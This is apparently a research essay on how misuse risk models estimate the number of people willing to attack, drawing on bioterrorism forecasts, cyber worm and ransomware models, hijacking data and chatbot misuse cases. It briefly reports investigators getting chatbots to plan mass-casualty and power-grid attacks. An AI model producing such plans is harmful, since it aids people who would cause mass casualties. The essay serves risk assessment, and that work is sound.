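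Nobody can score the answers on intent, because there will never be a count of the people who spent a month of 2026 working on an epidemic weapon. Respondents will not find out whether they were wrong by a factor of ten. The overall risk forecasts can be scored, but slowly. Each year without an epidemic slightly favours a forecaster who said 0.3% over one who said 1.5%, and it would take about 250 such years for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1. The only track record available is how accurate similar people have been on other forecasts.

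An early example is US Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey, in which, according to Righetti, experts gave a 50% probability to an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. This happened if any such attack counts, since al-Qaeda in Iraq was behind a peak in these attacks in 2007, but not if the experts meant an attack that killed thousands. A single forecast of 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so this one can't show whether the experts were good judges of terrorists' intentions.

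The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants debated their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers feared that discussing the most extreme biological questions would produce dangerous information, so they asked those questions in separate surveys without written reasons. In the final survey, the superforecasters' median probability that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.012%, and the biological risk specialists' was 1.01%, about 84 times as high.

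Only seven specialists answered that last survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and they believe their specialists were more worried than attendees at a typical health security conference would be. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* identifies three surveys on that subject, including this tournament, and argues that two used biased methods and the third had a small sample.

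The forecasters' reasoning is more informative here than their extinction estimates. They disagreed about whether to count only successful uses of biological weapons or also attempts. Most counted only events that would have met the question's threshold, so their starting rate for attacks by non-state actors was zero. Many then asked why anyone would choose a weapon that is hard to make and impossible to aim. This doubt is reasonable for governments and most terrorist groups, but some forecasters pointed out that it applies less to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

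Williams also notes that the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks, even though the specialists predicted greater risk overall. One of her explanations is that people did not connect their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. The 2025 panel's answers on intent suggest the same problem. Two of the tournament's biological questions were due for scoring in 2024, but they concerned malaria deaths and vaccines, not attackers.

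Parry and colleagues could check their respondents' forecasts against the results of a laboratory trial within months. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would succeed, about five times the actual rate. The superforecasters came closest, at 16%, while the virologists predicted 40%. The virologists also expected 30% to succeed without language models, more than four times the actual rate. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But there is no sign that expertise in virology helped people predict what beginners could do, and it seems even less likely to help them predict who will become violent.

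The trial result changed the respondents' forecasts of risk little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial result most accurately also disagreed about the risk, with the middle half of their original forecasts ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

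One hypothetical question gives an indirect view of what the forecasters assume about intent. Their median risk forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If AI helped nobody else and attracted no new attackers, that increase implies that novices accounted for about a third of the original risk. This is close to Righetti's baseline, in which 31% of attacks come from people without biology doctorates. But his figure covers only lone attackers, while the forecast covers every human cause, so the forecasters may be assuming that novices are considerably more dangerous than he does.

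**AI progress.** Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, even though they overestimated how well novices would do with it. Both the experts and the superforecasters predicted too late a date for the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds early, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. After learning the trial result, respondents in the later survey expected only 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, and laboratory results may or may not do the same.

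Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial, but they too predicted that the virology result would come years later than it did, so accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. The errors also went in opposite directions, so a modeller can't correct for them by moving every expert estimate the same way. None of these results shows how accurately forecasters estimate the number of people who want to cause mass harm. But they suggest that forecasts of what AI can do will go out of date sooner than forecasts about attackers, and that a panel's estimate of future risk can be too low even if its intent rate is right.

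### Can language models stand in for experts?

A Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the panel of experts with language models, which can finish in minutes. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarised the answers anonymously, and the five copies then revised their estimates.

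The researchers tested the method on cyber risk. They hid one AI agent's score on a security test and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Across three such tests, the correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. They also reused a question about the chance of a successful cyberattack that two human panels had answered. The human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel of GPT-5.1 copies came within 5 points of one human panel, and a panel of Claude Opus 4.1 copies was 12.8 points away from the same one.

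These results don't carry over to intent. To estimate a hidden score, the panel could draw on a table of similar scores and a description of the agent. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the correlation on one test fell to about zero or below. The intent rate has no table of known values, and the relevant descriptions cover only a handful of disputed cases. Lorenz and Fritz did not test the method on the number of attackers or their motives, and they recommend validating it in each new field before relying on it.

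Simulated experts may also agree with one another too readily. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five copies of the model the same superforecaster persona, the panel's average estimates moved by only two or three percentage points, so the different backgrounds had added little and the five copies were closer to one opinion than to five. Simulated experts are cheap, so they would still be useful for testing questions before putting them to people, for instance to see whether asking for a number of attackers instead of a proportion changes the answer. Another weakness in using them to estimate intent rates is that a model trained on the published literature may simply repeat Righetti's 0.3 per million, which a modeller could mistake for independent support.

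## How do cyber risk models count attackers?

Hackers attack companies every day, and most of them want money. A modeller can therefore start from criminal groups that already exist, whereas someone modelling epidemic terrorism has to estimate how many people might one day want to start an epidemic. Security companies, police forces and victims publish figures on the criminal groups, which the industry calls cyber threat intelligence. Modellers can also find their mistakes sooner. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but annual losses don't change, so someone can go back and look for the error. A comparable test of Righetti's baseline for epidemics would take about 2,000 years.

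The figures have large gaps, though. Criminals mostly advertise their successes, and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations, so failed attempts leave few traces. Murray and colleagues, who built nine cyber risk models at the research organisation SaferAI, found widely different values for the same statistic across sources.

The number of attackers also depends on whether the unit is groups, software variants or people. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. One security company counted 43 ransomware groups that listed victims before police disrupted LockBit, then the most active group, and 68 afterwards. Another count rose from 68 groups in 2023 to 95 in 2024, while the FBI counted 67 new ransomware variants in 2024. The number of groups would rise without any new criminals if LockBit's former partners started again under several new names.

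### Five tiers of attacker

SaferAI sorts attackers with a five-tier scale that researchers at RAND published in 2024. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for GovAI by Halstead and Righetti (2026), uses the same scale and adds rough numbers of attackers from a small survey. The report counts each state as one attacker.

| Tier | Typical attacker | Budget for one operation | Estimated number |
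|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist, working for days | $1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | Individual professional, working for weeks | $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group of ten, working for months | $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | State team of 100, such as North Korea's or Iran's | $10 million | 10–50 |
| 5 | State team of 1,000, such as those of the US, China or Russia | $1 billion | 5 |

SaferAI's nine models cover all five tiers, from hobbyists who trick companies into paying false invoices to states that steal weapons designs. Murray and colleagues chose attack types that were already common and dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. The models therefore describe how AI would help existing kinds of attacker much better than they describe newcomers.

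### Counting ransomware groups

Murray and colleagues publish one baseline in detail. It covers tier 3 groups that extort companies with 75 to 250 employees. These groups are "affiliates", which means that they rent their software from a larger criminal operator. The modellers start with all affiliates and narrow them down:

| Step | Share kept | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight large operators | | 700 |
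| Have about ten members | One third | 200 |
| Target companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both lock and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Get in by the route the model covers | 29% | 10 |

The starting number of 700 affiliates is based on three operators with 150 each and five with 50 each. LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak, and the other operators' numbers are guesses based on comparison with it. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 operators exist, but this calculation includes only eight. If the other 72 had an average of five affiliates each, the starting number would be 1,060 and every later row would be about 50% higher.

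The last two percentages are shares of attacks, not groups. If all 32 remaining groups use the modelled route for 29% of their attacks, the model should have 32 attackers who each make fewer attempts. The total number of attempts would be about the same, but the distinction matters because experts later give separate estimates of how AI would change the number of groups and the attempts per group.

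The 90% range for the number of groups is 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues calculate its ends by setting several of the shares low at once or high at once, which tends to make the range too wide. But they keep the figure of 700 fixed, although it is one of the least certain inputs.

They estimate that each group makes 200 attempts per year, with a range of 75 to 500. Oddly, they also estimate that a group can carry out at most 150, which is below their best guess. A separate estimate based on past attacks was 350. An attempt begins when a group tries to enter a particular company's network, so searching thousands of networks for a weak one doesn't count. One phishing campaign may send thousands of emails, so counting emails instead of the people who click on them would greatly change the number of attempts in SaferAI's phishing models.

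Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year. The model has five technical stages with baseline success rates between 50% and 80%, and about 30% of victims then pay:

2,000 × 60% × 50% × 70% × 65% × 80% ≈ 218 successful attacks a year

218 × 30% ≈ 66 payments a year

This calculation leaves out any stage that the modellers thought at least 85% likely to succeed, so the true products are probably somewhat lower. But it also uses most likely values, and the mean number of attempts is closer to 3,000.

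The model's figure of about 22 successful attacks per group per year looks high compared with LockBit's record. Murray and colleagues cite about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023. That is 2.6 a year for each of its 193 affiliates, about an eighth of the model's figure. Attacks in other countries, unreported attacks and inactive affiliates could explain the gap, or the model could overestimate how often groups attempt attacks.

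### From test scores to numbers of attackers

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues use two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty, then ask experts to estimate the new value of each factor in the model if an AI system could do a given task and all the easier ones. For instance, experts estimate how many groups would carry out this kind of attack if AI could do the hardest BountyBench task.

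The experts had to assume that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI system, and the models leave out any improvement in defences. The models therefore overstate the risk if safeguards work or if defenders use AI to fix flaws first.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for the ransomware model, discussed them with the others in an online workshop, and revised them. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, attempts per group and damage, than about the chance of success at each stage. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about the chance of success stayed about the same.

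This is partly because a success rate can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A stage that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.7. Even if AI made all five technical stages and the payment certain, the number of payments per attempt would rise only 30-fold.

The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some argued that the main barrier to becoming an affiliate is getting an operator's acceptance, and that AI doesn't help with this. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator, using old, publicly available ransomware code, but sceptics replied that victims pay only groups with a reputation. The experts agreed that AI could automate the slowest work and so allow more attempts per group, but some thought groups would hold back to avoid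 attracting police attention.

One of their arguments does not require any new criminals. The ten groups in the model are among about 200 tier 3 affiliates, and AI could lead some of the other 190 to switch to this kind of attack. That would raise the count in this model but might lower it in another, so adding up the increases from all nine models could overstate the growth in crime.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, the ransomware model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts, which were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When both groups gave estimates for the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, attempts per group and damage were each 70% lower, their product would be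 97% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts' estimates lowered the risk in two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Some argued that current AI tools could slow or mislead attackers. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed their uncertainty. Suppose the baseline best guess is 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40. Under the distribution that Murray and colleagues use, the mean is about 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of only 9 to 16, the mean drops to about 12.2, so the estimated risk falls even though the best guess rose.

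### How much of the added risk comes from more attackers?

Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues divide the increase among them using logarithms:

share due to a factor = log(growth in that factor) ÷ sum of the logs for all four factors

In an invented example, AI doubles the number of groups, raises attempts per group and the success rate by 50% each, and raises damage by 20%. Total risk grows 5.4-fold, and the number of groups accounts for 41% of the increase. If a factor falls, its share is negative, and the formula then sums the absolute values of the logs.

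No single factor dominated across the nine models. One that caused much of the increase in risk in one model could have little effect in another, or even reduce the risk. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. In the models, more groups attacked small companies as AI improved, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. Most of these results come from the simulated experts, who matched human experts on probabilities but gave lower estimates of quantities. The contribution from new attackers is therefore probably larger than modelled.

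Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures also describe AI systems from October 2025, when the best recorded score on the hardest part of BountyBench was 12.5%.

### Attackers who don't exist yet

Scaling up today's number of attackers doesn't work if that number is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attacks that a group can't currently carry out. Halstead and Righetti address it by asking how many people would attack if they could. With this approach, cyber models again depend on the intent rate.

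Halstead and Righetti study worms, programs that spread from one computer to another without further help from the attacker, and in particular worms that destroy or lock data. The two largest recent examples are both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, which North Korea released, did at least $1 billion of damage, and that Russia's NotPetya did about $10 billion. Both worms relied on what they call elite exploits, rare tools for breaking into widely used software without any action by the victim. The US National Security Agency had developed these tools, and a hacking group had leaked them.

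The model multiplies the chance that a tier is capable of such an attack by its "willingness", the chance that at least one member would launch one within a year if able. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's estimates and the survey medians. The last column converts their estimates into a rate per attacker, using the numbers of attackers given earlier.

| Tier | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters | Willing per million attackers per year |
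|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% | 4.6 |
| 2: professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% | 19–190 |
| 3: criminal groups | 4% | 60% | 90% | 41–410 |
| 4: states such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% | 820–4,100 |
| 5: leading states | 3% | 35% | 5% | 6,100 |

Halstead and Righetti conclude that willingness declines as attackers become more sophisticated. Their figures imply the opposite per attacker, with a leading state over 1,000 times as likely to attack as a hobbyist. The more sophisticated tiers have low totals only because they have so few members. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

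The choice affects the results when AI helps only part of a tier. If a quarter of tier 2 hackers become able to attack, the model's formula multiplies 25% by the 85% chance that at least one hacker is willing, which gives a 21% chance of an attack. That is correct if either every member of the tier is able or none is. But an 85% chance of at least one willing hacker implies an average of 1.9 willing hackers a year. If each of them independently has a one in four chance of being able, the chance of an attack is 1 − e^(−1.9 × 0.25), or 38%. With the superforecasters' 99% figure for willingness, the two methods give 25% and 68%.

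### Do hackers lack the ability or the desire?

The high figures for hobbyists and professionals are based largely on past cases. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset of 17 major worms from between 1998 and 2023, 13 of them from before 2006. Individual hackers seem to have released many of the early ones, sometimes just to show off. Halstead and Righetti argue that such people still exist and that better security now stops them.

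There is good evidence that worms became harder to make. Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates in 2003, and a change in 2004 raised the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti cite a study which estimates that ILOVEYOU, a worm from 2000 that infected about 50 million computers, took one person two weeks to make. They think WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a year of work by state-level hackers.

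The evidence on desire is weaker. Halstead and Righetti confidently attribute only three of the 13 early worms to individual hackers, and tentatively attribute another five. Only two of the 13 destroyed data. Most of the others clogged networks, sent spam or disabled security software, although their creators could often have added a destructive element. If individuals created both destructive worms, that rate of two in eight years implies a 22% chance of at least one in a given year. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine early worms by individuals who wanted to cause some kind of destruction, which implies a 39% to 68% chance. Their 99% estimate for hobbyists therefore depends on the further argument that, among a million people, at least one would surely do it. At the rate of 0.3 per million that Righetti assumes for biology PhDs, the chance would be only 26%. Nobody has measured the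 rate for hackers, but it should be higher, since destroying data is much less extreme than starting an epidemic.

Motives may also have changed since 2005. Someone who can make an elite exploit today can sell it to a broker for $1 million to $7 million, which is a strong reason not to use it for vandalism. If AI gave thousands of people the same ability, the price would collapse and that reason would disappear.

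Fear of punishment restrains some attackers. In 2008, a criminal group built a worm called Conficker that spread to about 10 million computers, but it attracted so much attention that the group never used it for a major attack. Russia, which rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, arrested members of the DarkSide group after its attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Professional criminals have a business to protect, so these cases are weak evidence of how a hobbyist who wants to impress other hackers would behave.

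The 2017 leak comes closest to a direct test, because it made the hardest part of a destructive worm freely available to everyone. Two states used it within about ten weeks, and no individual is known to have released anything comparable. Halstead and Righetti explain this by arguing that the remaining work was still too hard for individuals to finish before most computers had received the security update. They may be right, but one unidentified developer built a worm called EternalRocks from seven of the leaked tools within about a month. It contained nothing destructive, and the developer shut it down after the press noticed it.

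The record supports Halstead and Righetti's view that many individuals once caused disruption and then lost the ability to do so, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that one of them would destroy data on a large scale. If each hobbyist were a tenth as likely to be willing as their estimate implies, the annual chance that at least one is willing would fall from 99% to 37%.

### The dispute over states

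The survey had 21 respondents in its first round and 17 in its second, including 13 superforecasters each time. The willingness figures come from the second round, when only four experts replied, so a single expert could shift the median considerably. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. They left their own estimates out of the 16-page summary that respondents read, which avoided the anchoring problem in Righetti's earlier review. However, they later moved several of their capability estimates towards the survey results, so those estimates agree with the survey partly because of that adjustment.

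They moved their willingness estimates much less, and large gaps remain. The median expert thought there was a 35% chance each year that a leading state would release a destructive worm if able, compared with 5% for the median superforecaster and 3% for the authors. The authors argue that worms are hard to control and can harm the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. States can also use the same tools for spying, which other governments largely tolerate. North Korea worries less about diplomatic consequences, but targeted thefts have brought in far more money than WannaCry did. WannaCry's payment addresses received about $250,000, while one theft from a cryptocurrency exchange brought in up to $1.5 billion.

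The historical record narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Halstead and Righetti count one attack by a leading state in 26 years, or 4% a year. The 90% confidence interval for a single event in that period is 0.2% to 18%, much wider than their stated range of 1% to 5%. That interval includes the superforecasters' 5% but not the experts' 35%. For North Korea, they infer an upper bound of 8% a year from 12 years without an attack, but the bound at 95% confidence is about 25%. Both bounds assume that North Korea was able to launch a major worm throughout those years. If it lacked the tools until the 2017 leak, it had one good opportunity and took it, which would support the experts' higher figure.

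The paper also estimates the risk from war, but only war between leading states. This excludes the conflict with Ukraine during which Russia released NotPetya, because Ukraine is not a leading state on this scale.

These differences greatly affect the baseline. Multiplying each group's median estimates of capability and willingness, then combining the five tiers, gives an annual chance of a major destructive worm of 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Multiplying medians can exaggerate such gaps, but the experts' figure fits poorly with recent history. The dataset records no major worm between 2018 and 2023. Six such years in a row would have about a 6% chance if the annual risk were 38%, and a 17% chance if it were 26%.

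The largest disagreement is about criminal groups, not states. The paper's estimate of their willingness is 4%, compared with 60% for the experts and 90% for the superforecasters. The 4% estimate is based on the fact that no such group is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause widespread destruction. This disagreement has less effect on the baseline because few criminal groups can currently make elite exploits, but it would matter much more if AI enabled them to do so.

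### What happens if AI removes the obstacle?

Survey respondents considered a scenario in which anyone could download an AI system and use it without safeguards, and a study at the end of 2025 had found that the system enabled 25% of tier 2 hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. In this scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all destructive worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model, which counts only the first major attack, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

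The number of new attackers in this scenario depends heavily on whether AI also helps with tasks other than writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti estimate that only 8% of tier 2 hackers could build a destructive worm if given the exploits. If that share doesn't change, the model's formula gives a 1.7% annual chance of an attack by this tier (25% × 8% × 85%). At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage is $170 million a year. If AI also makes the remaining work easy, the annual chance is 21% and the expected damage is $2.1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti think an AI system that is good at writing exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both depend on general programming ability.

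The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when leading AI systems were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at producing working exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. They had not studied the system's exploit skills in depth, but they found it hard to rule out that an openly available version without safeguards would reach the 25% level. They did not consider the condition met because Anthropic had not released such a version when they wrote in 2026.

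## Does the number who try stay fixed when attacks get easier?

Most misuse risk models represent AI's effect as a higher chance that an attack succeeds. They multiply that chance by an intent rate from a time when attacks were harder. Righetti compares two people considering a biological weapon. One expects it to take a year and have a 1% chance of working, while the other expects three months and a 20% chance. He thinks the first is less likely to try.

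His own model adjusts for this only roughly. In his AI scenario he doubles the intent rate for everyone except biology PhDs, and he leaves a formal link between ability and intent to future work. The strength of that link depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic but don't try because they expect to fail, and nobody has counted them.

### Who might switch weapons?

The most obvious people to switch to biological attacks are those who already attack with guns or explosives. Public mass shooters in the United States number about 0.015 per million adults a year. If all of them had tried to cause an epidemic instead, and science graduates were as likely as anyone else to be among them, the rate for graduates in Righetti's main table would rise only from 0.03 to 0.045 per million. Switching matters more if the rate in his appendix, 0.001 per million, is right, because that rate would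 double if 7% of the shooters switched.

A few of the plotters in Binder's data who gave up on CBRN weapons and turned to conventional ones would plausibly have carried on if the work had been easier, though some may have lost interest. Organisations can also add a weapon without giving up the old ones. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) describes the laboratories for chemical and biological research that US forces found in al-Qaeda's compounds in Afghanistan, at a time when the group was killing people with bombs and aircraft.

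There are also good reasons to expect few attackers to switch. Most terrorists want attention or political gains more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and Righetti notes that a bombing or an assassination often serves those aims better. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Righetti cites research finding that lone actors typically choose simpler plots. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, though they eventually went ahead.

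AI could remove some of these reasons but not others. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) calls it unlikely that Islamic State or al-Qaeda will pursue such weapons, "given the difficulties involved and easier alternatives". That forecast would need revising if the difficulties shrank. Better tools would not remove a group's fear of infecting its own side, though a lone attacker with no side to protect has less reason to worry about that.

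Terrorists' aims also change over time. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reports that left-wing groups generally tried to limit casualties, while religious fundamentalist groups tried to maximise them. In its data, religious groups made up 17% of the terrorist groups founded before 2001 and 40% of those founded from 2001 to 2006. But 23 of the 52 new religious groups emerged in Iraq after the invasion, and groups fighting a local war have little reason to start a global epidemic.

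### Hijackers and metal detectors

The best numbers on how attackers respond to difficulty come from aircraft hijackings. In early 1973, US airports introduced metal detectors and put more police at passenger checkpoints. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses records of 828 hijacking attempts before 1986 to estimate how the rate of new attempts changed after these security changes. The percentages below are converted from the paper's coefficients.

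| Hijacking attempts | Change in rate after February 1973 |
|---|---|
| All | −61% |
| Flights from the United States | −80% |
| Flights from elsewhere | −48% |
| Non-terrorist | −63% |
| Terrorist | −47% (not statistically significant) |

For flights from the United States, the estimated chance of success fell from 30% to 5%. The drop in attempts is consistent with an earlier forecast in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978). The paper estimated that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more US hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place, which implies that screening prevented roughly 80% to 85% of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened.

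The data from Dugan and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the new measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. With only 123 terrorist cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% fall to a 17% rise, and the difference between terrorist and other hijackings could easily be due to chance (z = 0.78). Terrorists may well be harder to deter, partly because they can gain from an attack that fails by the researchers' definition. The researchers counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death, which would make the attacks of 11 September 2001 failures.

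People who gave up hijacking may have turned to other violence. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested this with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, the study found that metal detectors cut hijackings by just over 12 a quarter but raised other hostage-takings by four or five, which would replace a third or somewhat more of the hijackings prevented. An updated analysis found about nine more attacks with casualties per quarter in the short run and 12 in the long run.

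Those figures are weaker evidence of switching than they seem, because most of the hijackings that screening prevented were probably not terrorist. A fall of 12 a quarter is 48 a year, and Dugan and colleagues classed only 123 hijackings in their whole dataset as terrorist. Many hijackers of the period wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom, and someone who wanted to reach Havana would probably not have planted a bomb instead. Part of the rise in deadly attacks may have had other causes that coincided with the new detectors.

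CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention research, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about six per unit of time, other attacks rose by about seven, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Attackers switching completely from hijackings to other attacks would produce this pattern, but so could noisy data. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the review mostly covers the same history again.

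Other changes in risk and reward affected attackers. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, the rate of attempts to divert flights there fell by about a third. Gaibulloev and Sandler cite research which found that concessions to kidnappers increased kidnappings by 64% to 87%.

I expect the effect to be weaker for biological weapons. A hijacker deterred by a metal detector could choose a different crime the same week, but a gunman who wanted to start an epidemic would face months of unfamiliar work. The hijacking studies also measure what happens when an attack gets harder, and people who have settled on one weapon may not switch to another that gets easier.

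### Imitation and publicity

Successful attacks can attract new attackers even if attacks get no easier. In November 1971, a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline, parachuted from the plane and disappeared. A series of similar hijackings followed. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Robert Holden, who estimated that each successful US hijacking for extortion led to two more attempts, half of them within about 44 days, and that each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 more. He found no such effect for failed hijackings.

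If each success inspires c further attempts, and a share p of attempts succeed, then each attempt leads on average to c × p more, which inspire others in turn:

total attempts per original attempt = 1 ÷ (1 − c × p)

Imitation accounted for 85% of extortion hijackings in Holden's estimate, so there were 6.7 hijackings in total for each original one. In the formula, making attacks easier also increases imitation, because it raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. In Righetti's AI scenario, a science graduate who tries has about a 3.6% chance of releasing a working virus. With two imitators per success, imitation would add only 8% to the number of attempts on average. These extra attempts would not be spread evenly over time, since there would be none before the first success and possibly a cluster after it.

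Righetti also cites research suggesting that media coverage of public shootings inspires further shootings, but he doesn't estimate how many. Jihadist attacks in the West more than tripled in the 2010s and fell again after Islamic State lost its territory. The attackers mostly used weapons such as guns, knives and vehicles, which had not suddenly become easier to get. The number of people willing to attack can evidently triple within a decade for reasons other than attacks getting easier, so a rise in attempts after a new AI release would not show that AI had caused it.

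COVID-19 showed the whole world what a contagious disease can do. RAND examined how Islamic State and al-Qaeda talked about the pandemic and found no sign that it had led them to pursue biological weapons. *Going Viral* (2022), an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reaches a similar view for terrorism in general. It argues that the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults and a few other extremists, but that it showed most groups how little control they would have over a contagious weapon. The effect on the rare groups that want global destruction might take decades to appear.

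This is decent evidence that publicity about disease doesn't by itself create many attackers. It is weaker evidence about what would follow a deliberate epidemic, because COVID-19 was not an attack that anyone could copy. In Holden's data, only successful attacks inspired more, and no terrorist has ever carried out a successful epidemic attack. Both analyses also focus on organised groups, while Righetti's model is about individuals. *Going Viral* finds personal motives, such as grudges or delusions, in about 17% of recorded bioterrorism incidents and says these cases need separate assessment.

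### What chatbot records can measure

Some attackers now discuss their plans with AI systems, which might eventually provide better data on intent than plots that police happen to discover. The known cases are few and varied:

- AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting in February 2026. She opened another.
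- Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that he or she may have used AI to plan it. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a review of terrorists' use of chatbots by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, opens with this case.
- In Florida, OpenAI's safety systems flagged a man who had described plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. The FBI brought in local investigators and he pleaded guilty, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.
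- Charles (2026), in *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts*, describes the arrest of a teenager accused of planning to murder family members.

None of these people is known to have wanted an epidemic. But Righetti notes that people with ideologies that could motivate starting an epidemic have experimented with AI, and he cites the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomber believed it was wrong to bring people into the world. His use of explosives is slight evidence that even someone with an extreme belief may prefer a familiar weapon.

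Prosecutions like these can't show whether AI has increased the number of attackers. Suppose ten people a year plan an attack, and they use chatbots at the same rate as the public. If that rate rises from 20% to 60%, the number of plotters who use a chatbot would rise from two to six, even though the total number of plotters hasn't changed. A researcher would need to compare attackers' use of AI with that of similar people who didn't attack, and finding that attackers used it more still wouldn't prove that AI caused their decision to attack.

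AI companies report on accounts they have banned for misuse, but they choose which cases to describe. Bans also apply to accounts, so a count of them could include one person several times. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had at least two accounts. Someone who uses a downloaded model on a private computer wouldn't appear in these reports at all.

Flagged questions are even weaker evidence of attempts. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes federal investigators who posed as ordinary users, and novelists, students and worried people can also ask alarming questions. Even when someone may have a weapon, the motive can be unclear. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) covers a "doomsday prepper" whose home police raided, and we can't tell from that description alone whether he meant to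 attack anyone.

False alarms are almost unavoidable because so few people intend mass harm. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are seriously working on an epidemic weapon. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1,009 people, and fewer than 1% of them would be real attackers. If a frightening film led another thousand curious people to ask about epidemics, and the filter flagged them all, the number of flags would roughly double while the number of attempts stayed the same.

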